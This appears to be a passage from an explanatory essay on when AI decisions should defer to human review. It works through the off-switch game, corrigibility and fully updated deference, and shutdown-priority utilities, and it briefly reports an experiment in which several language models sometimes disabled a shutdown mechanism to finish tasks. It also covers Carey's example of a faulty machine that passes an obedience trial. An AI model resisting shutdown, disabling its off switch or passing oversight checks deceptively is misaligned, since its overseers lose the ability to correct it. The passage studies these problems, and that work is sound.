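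*Managing the Human Fallback* points out that keeping workers in practice lowers output while they learn if they are less accurate than the AI. Suppose the hospital gives its doctor 50 of the 800 cases that the machine is confident about. The doctor errs on 5% of them and the machine on 2%, so the practice causes 1.5 extra errors. If the doctor only records an answer and the machine's decision stands, there are no extra errors, and the practice takes about five hours. Radiologists in screening programmes could also lose practice. With 44% fewer readings, a radiologist who used to read 5,000 mammograms a year would read about 2,800, unless the programme gave the work to fewer people.

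### Conditions for review to work

Four things separate the Swedish trial from the two failures:

| | Breast screening | Waymo in the power cut | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flow of cases** | Steady, by appointment | A surge with a single cause | One sudden emergency |
| **Time to think** | Plenty | Very little once the queue had formed | Less than a minute |
| **Practice** | Thousands of cases a year for most readers | Routine requests, but few outages on this scale | Almost none for this failure |
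| **Safe default while waiting** | The woman waits for her result | Stopping, which is safe for one car but not for many | None |

The default matters most because a safe one can make up for some of the other weaknesses, and without it they all become urgent. If cases can safely wait until tomorrow, reviewers can spread a Monday surge over the week, and a reviewer who is out of practice has time to look something up or ask a colleague.

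Bainbridge applies the same logic to breakdowns. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should stop automatically. If it can be left alone for several minutes, a person can work out what to do. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable, and if nobody can build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. An aircraft that has lost its speed readings is between these cases because it has to keep flying but doesn't need a new plan every second. A system that held the wings level, kept the nose angle and engine power roughly constant, and told the crew what had failed might have given the pilots of flight 447 time to find the right procedure.

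An organisation can run drills to find out in advance which of these conditions it lacks. Koopman suggested to Axios that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. On a quiet afternoon, a hospital could replay a day's cases as if a faulty scanner had made the system unsure of all of them, with only the usual doctors on duty. It could then measure how long the last patient would have waited and how many of the doctors' answers were still right by the end.

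## Uncertainty about what people want

Premise 3, that a person would err less than the machine, is most plausible when the uncertainty is about what a patient wants, although the person is then the patient and not necessarily the doctor. Patients usually know more about their own wishes than anyone else does, and much of what they know is not in any record. They can still be wrong, because they change their minds and misjudge how they will feel later. But saying whether they would accept a higher risk of bleeding for a better chance of survival takes them much less practice, time and information than a doctor needs to work out whether they have a clot. A hospital can therefore usually assume that patients have an advantage over the machine in judging their own wishes, whereas it has to find out whether its doctors have one in judging facts.

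### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They imagine a machine whose only aim is to do what is best for a person, but which is unsure what that is. The machine moves first and has three options:

1. Act immediately, which brings the person a benefit of U. U is negative if the action does harm.
2. Switch itself off, which brings a benefit of 0.
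3. Propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, for a benefit of U, or switches the machine off, for 0.

A machine that takes its goal as certain has a reason to disable its off switch if the person might press it by mistake. As Stuart Russell, one of the researchers, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Doubt about the goal changes this. If the person always judges correctly, they stop the action exactly when U is negative, so waiting is worth the expected value of whichever is larger, U or zero:

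E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right side is the value of the better of the other two options, so waiting is never worse than either. The machine learns from the person's choice whether U is positive, and information can't have negative value for a machine that uses it correctly.

Suppose a hospital system is considering an operation that will certainly give a patient several more years of life and take away their voice. The only uncertainty is whether this patient would want it. If so, the operation is worth 10 to them, and if not, −20. The system estimates a 60% chance that they want it. Operating without asking is therefore worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and not operating is worth 0. Asking a patient who always answers correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the operation goes ahead only when the patient wants it.

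A patient who is in pain or has misunderstood the question may give the wrong answer. If that happens 20% of the time, asking is worth 60% × 80% × 10 − 40% × 20% × 20 = 3.2, which is still the best option. If the system had been 95% sure that the patient wanted the operation, operating would be worth 8.5, and asking would be worth only 7.4 at the same error rate.

| Chance that the patient wants the operation | Operate without asking | Ask a patient who never errs | Ask a patient who errs 20% of the time | Asking is best if the patient errs less than |
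|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −11 | 3 | −0.4 | 18% |
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 | 43% |
| 67% | 0 | 6.7 | 4 | 50% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2% |

The last column peaks at two-thirds instead of 50% because an unwanted operation is twice as bad as a missed one. At two-thirds, operating and doing nothing have the same expected value.

The last column is another form of the comparative rule for deferral. It gives the machine's error rate when it follows its best guess, weighted by the stakes, and asking is best when the patient's error rate is lower. The mathematics is the same for wishes as for facts, but the person's error rate behaves differently. A blurred scan makes both the machine and the doctor less reliable, but a patient who has never told anyone what they want can be quite clear about it while the machine is only 67% sure. Greater uncertainty about a person's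 wishes therefore strengthens the case for asking them, as long as they are reliable enough.

### Limits of the off-switch argument

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler would press a big red stop button for no good reason, so the car should not have one within the toddler's reach.

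Their general result uses a more realistic model of human error, in which people err less often when more is at stake. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting beats the best alternative by

σ² × R − |μ| × C

R measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. If the switch went off at random, R would be zero and waiting could only do harm. With a toddler, R would be close to zero, and the car's σ is small as well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any distribution of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the machine's best choice depends on only five statistics.

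A machine made permanently unsure so that it always asks can get worse results. If the evidence supports 95% confidence but the machine acts as if it were 60%, it will ask the patient, who errs 20% of the time, and the expected benefit will be 7.4 instead of the 8.5 it would get by acting without asking. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine did the most good when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerated doubt did more damage when the machine had more actions to choose from.

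The argument also assumes that only the person can supply the missing information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with another source of it might have a reason to disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. For example, a hospital system might find a letter in which the patient wrote down their wishes last year. If the patient is now confused, the letter could be more reliable than their answer, but it could also be out of date.

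A rational person can give a harmful answer because they know less than the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber and colleagues, considers people and machines with different information. Suppose a patient definitely wants an operation if it will work, but isn't sure it will. Success is worth 10 and failure −20. The patient thinks the chance of success is 60%, so they refuse. The machine has a new scan showing that the chance is 95%. By its calculation, operating is worth 8.5 and waiting for the patient's answer is worth 0, because the patient will refuse. No hospital should want a machine that operates on people who have refused. A yes-or-no answer depends both on how bad a failed operation would be, which the patient can judge best, and on the odds, which the scan shows more accurately. The machine could show the patient the scan before asking, or ask only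 how bad failure would be for them.

### Obedience to people who make mistakes

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) considered a machine that treats each order from a person as evidence about what the person wants, then either obeys or does something else. They proved that a machine that acts on its best estimate of the person's wishes does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the person never gives a wrong order. A self-driving car, for example, should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who turns on manual mode by accident.

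All of the gain comes from disobedience, because a machine that follows an order achieves only what the order achieves. In the simulations, the machine obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. The eventual gain was larger when the person was less rational, but the machine also took longer to learn from that person's orders.

The proof assumes that the person's wishes stay the same. But a patient might choose a painkiller that keeps them alert for nine mornings in a row, then ask for the stronger one on the tenth because they have had enough of the pain. A machine that assumes fixed wishes may treat the tenth request as a mistake, whereas a nurse would ask the patient about it.

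Writers on AI safety worry that a machine will defer less to people as it learns what they want. They call this the "problem of fully updated deference", after an article on the website Arbital that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* cites. In the operation example, a machine that has become 99% sure has a reason to ask the patient only if the patient errs less than 2% of the time. Not asking loses little if the 99% is accurate, but if it is wrong, the machine has stopped asking the one person who could correct it.

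A person's choice can still leave a machine uncertain about their goal, though. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that this can happen even when the person is perfectly rational, if a different goal would have made the same choice equally good. A patient who turns down the operation may want to keep their voice, or may dread surgery of any kind. Either reason would explain the refusal, so the machine can't determine from it whether to suggest a smaller operation. Asking why would give it more information.

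### Machines with the wrong model of what people value

Milli and colleagues also found that when the machine's model left out something the person cared about, the machine obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Including irrelevant considerations was much safer, because the machine then obeyed more than it needed to and still eventually learned what the person wanted.

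Suppose a hospital system rates treatments only on survival, pain and time in hospital, and a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion that would improve all three. However the system weights these factors, refusing never comes out best, so it can only treat the refusal as a mistake. More evidence of the same kind would not help, because the patient's wishes are already clear.

Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period as a remedy, during which the machine obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain them. If it can't, the machine keeps obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this method did better than the original when the model was missing something, and just as well when it wasn't. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

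Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a programming error can entirely remove a machine's reason to defer. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. One machine in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever it learns about the person, and no order can change its decision. In 5% of cases, the result is −50. Even if every other case produced the best possible result, 2, the average would be −0.6.

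A shutdown button makes no difference if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the faulty machine calculates that obeying would be a mistake. If the programmers instead make the machine always shut down on command, the person can achieve an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting down any machine that starts on the risky one. But this fails too if the machine can bypass the button. Carey considers rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes even a sound machine shut down when it should be working. A reward that only makes up for the lost work can fail if avoiding the button gives the machine a tiny advantage.

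Carey also shows how a faulty machine could pass Milli and colleagues' trial period. Suppose a hospital's software uses the same code for stopping a drug and for halving the dose. Doctors order the drug stopped, and because the codes match, the system registers every prediction as correct. After the trial, it starts halving doses. Carey's preferred safeguard is a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong.

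These examples are invented, so they can't show how common such errors are. But a shutdown button is for when everything else has failed, so there is little reassurance in an argument that it will work as long as the designers made no mistakes. A machine that requests human input only when it is unsure will miss its confident errors about values, just as it misses those about facts, so somebody needs the power to intervene without being asked.

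### Conflicting wishes and the priority of shutdown

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rebuilt the off-switch game so that the machine learns what a person wants from a record of their choices. People in this version sometimes choose wrongly because they have trouble telling similar options apart. The main results are:

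| | Machine certain of the person's wishes | Machine uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Person never errs** | Waiting is as good as the best alternative | Waiting is always best |
| **Person sometimes errs** | Waiting is never best | Waiting is best if the machine's doubt is large enough relative to the person's errors |

With real people, then, a machine must be uncertain to defer, but uncertainty alone is not enough. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned from 30 error-prone choices. A method that made only a single best estimate of what the person wanted never deferred. Three methods that also estimated the uncertainty did defer in some cases, and their results differed little, although some used much cruder approximations.

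If there is a penalty for asking questions, a machine that is certain what a person wants never waits for an answer, even from someone who never errs. In the operation example, asking a patient who never errs gains 6 when the machine is 60% certain, 1 when it is 95% certain and 0.2 when it is 99% certain. With a penalty of 0.5 per question, asking is worthwhile in the first two cases but not the third. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise the machine for asking.

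People whose values conflict may be unable to rank two options, which makes their preferences incomplete. Suppose a patient rates an operation 8 for length of life and 3 for quality of life, and rates the alternative 4 and 8. The operation scores higher overall if length of life gets more than about 56% of the weight. A patient who gives it 50% on Monday and 60% on Tuesday will reverse their choice without having made a mistake on either day. A machine that assumes a single fixed scale of value will treat the reversal as an error and have less reason to consult the patient again. According to Benavoli and colleagues, the usual way of training chatbots has this flaw because it forces people to say which of two answers is better.

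One proposal is to let people say that they can't rank the options, and to have the machine learn more than one scale. No alternative is then clearly better than waiting for a rational person to decide, even if the machine is certain. This prevents the machine from dismissing the patient as unreliable, but when each option is better on one scale, the machine can't recommend one and the patient still has to choose.

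Non-Archimedean utilities are a way to make a machine obey a shutdown command. Ordinary utilities have the *Archimedean property*: enough small gains add up to more than any large one. If obeying the command is worth 100 and finishing a task is worth 10, a machine with 11 tasks left gains more by ignoring the command. Giving obedience infinite value doesn't work either, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 20, so the machine could no longer choose between tasks. Benavoli and colleagues instead have the machine rank options first by whether they obey the command and use the value of the tasks only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. To show that the problem is practical as well as theoretical, they cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, sometimes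 disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

Designers could build in this priority instead of having the machine learn it. That partly answers Carey's objection, because a mistake about what the person values could no longer outweigh the command, though a mistake in the priority rule still could. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to implement the rule in a real system. They also point out that shutdown has to leave things in a safe state, for example by having a qualified pilot ready when an autopilot disconnects. Even that may not be enough, since Air France 447 had qualified pilots on board.

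A shutdown command with absolute priority applies however certain the machine is. It gives people a reason to keep a human on the loop at all times, but does little to support the idea that uncertain cases especially need one.

### Moral uncertainty in public decisions

The off-switch game assumes that somebody knows, at least roughly, what they want. Judges, regulators and engineers often have to decide what ought to happen and may not know. Cox calls this *normative uncertainty*. Even if a self-driving car could predict exactly who would be hurt if it swerved, its designers might still be unsure whether it should.

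Defenders of human judges want explanations in which the reasons that justify a decision match the reasons that actually produced it. Cox argues against preferring human judges on the ground that a judge may be unable to give such an explanation, and illustrates this with an imaginary lawsuit. A bystander called Turner hacks a runaway driverless car to save a crowd at a junction, knowing that the car will hit a cyclist, Primo. Primo survives and sues. The judge considers two views of the law equally likely to be right. Turner has a complete defence under one view because she acted to protect the public, but under the other, the defence doesn't cover using one person's body as a means of saving others.

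On each view, a ruling for the wrong side is an obvious and serious mistake. The judge has no reason left to favour either side, so Cox argues that it is rational to flip a coin. But the judge can't rationally admit this in the written opinion, because on both views a ruling based on a coin toss is wrong. The opinion will give the legal reasons for whichever side won, even though the coin toss decided the case.

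Cox thinks much the same happens when a judge leans towards one view, or breaks a tie by asking which side would be hurt less by losing. Even in an easy case, where every view the judge takes seriously leads to the same result, the opinion doesn't reveal which view the judge follows or how the judge would decide a harder case. This can happen even if the judge is neither biased nor careless. How much it matters depends on how often judges are torn, which is hard to find out because they have a good reason not to say so. The losing side can at least appeal against the published reasons, but a machine could publish reasons too, so this is no reason to prefer a human.

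Defenders of automated decisions often reply that people have a right only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whom Cox quotes, adds that developers have already built human judgment into automated decisions. Cox objects that this assumes the developers knew what "better" meant. If they didn't, they usually pick one view of what is better and build it in, which ignores the stakes.

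Suppose officials are deciding whether software should cut off benefits automatically. They give 60% credence to a moral view on which this is better than the present system by 1 unit, and 40% to a view on which it is a grave injustice, worse by 10 units. They would automate if they followed only the more likely view, but weighing both gives automation an expected value of (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 10) = −3.4, so they would keep the present system. (This assumes that a unit means the same on both views, which philosophers dispute.) If the more likely view ranks two options equally, officials who follow only that view might also choose the option that is worse on the other view, and gain nothing by it.

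This objection is strongest against machines with fixed objectives. As Cox notes, engineers have begun to design machines that treat their objectives as uncertain, as in the off-switch game. But such a machine needs somebody to ask, and a judge doesn't know what is just as directly as a patient knows their own wishes. Waiting for a person who is right only half the time is never worthwhile, at any level of doubt in the table above. If the judge is as unsure as the machine, the case for a human has to rest on the judge's authority to decide.

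Cox thinks the real question is whether people should settle a moral doubt once, with a general rule, or separately in each case. A self-driving car needs a rule made in advance because nobody has time to deliberate before a crash, and human drivers rely on rules of thumb too. Part of a court's purpose may be to confront hard cases as they arise. Goldfarb and Lindsay's economic argument leads to a similar division between the two kinds of decision.

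### Whose judgment counts when people disagree

Cox separates uncertainty from disagreement, since one person can be unsure alone and a country can be divided even if every citizen is certain. Some computer scientists have tried to avoid moral uncertainty by collecting public opinion. The best-known attempt is the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare. The results show what most players think, but people who are unsure what is right may still be unsure after reading them.

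The guarantee in the off-switch game also fails when people disagree. Suppose a machine's action would benefit its owner by 10 and harm a neighbour by 20. The owner, who holds the switch and knows exactly what they want, lets the action go ahead, for a total of −10. It would have been better for the machine to switch itself off than to wait for the owner's decision. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person has nothing to gain by lying to a machine that serves only them, but they expect that deception may arise when a machine serves several people. For example, two relatives who want different treatment for a patient could each exaggerate how strongly the patient felt.

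Asking a group doesn't necessarily settle the question, because the answer can depend on how somebody asks it. Cox borrows Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager's paradox about courts, which also applies to a hospital ethics committee. Suppose a 15-year-old has refused treatment, and the committee may approve it anyway only if the benefit is large enough to justify force and the patient is too young for the refusal to be binding.

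| Member | Is the benefit large enough? | Is the patient too young to refuse? | Treat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

If the committee votes on each condition separately, it finds that both are met and the hospital treats the patient, but if it votes directly on whether to treat, the hospital does not. When a machine refers the case to the committee, the answer depends on which question the committee is given, so whoever writes the question has some of the power to decide.

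Whose judgment should count depends on whose interests are at stake. If a treatment affects only the patient, the patient's judgment should count, and the doctor's role is to make sure the patient understands the choice. If the patient is unconscious, relatives can help by describing what the patient would have wanted, which may differ from what the relatives want. When two patients need the last intensive-care bed, neither patient's wishes can determine who gets it.

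Referring such a case to the doctor on duty doesn't settle the disagreement either. If half of the hospital's doctors would give the bed to the younger patient and half to the one who arrived first, who gets it depends on which doctor is working that day. A rule made in advance, by a body that patients can hold to account, would treat similar patients alike, but it might also commit the hospital to the wrong view for years. Doctors could be allowed to depart from the rule in cases the body did not foresee, if they record their reasons. The body could then use those records to decide whether to change the rule.
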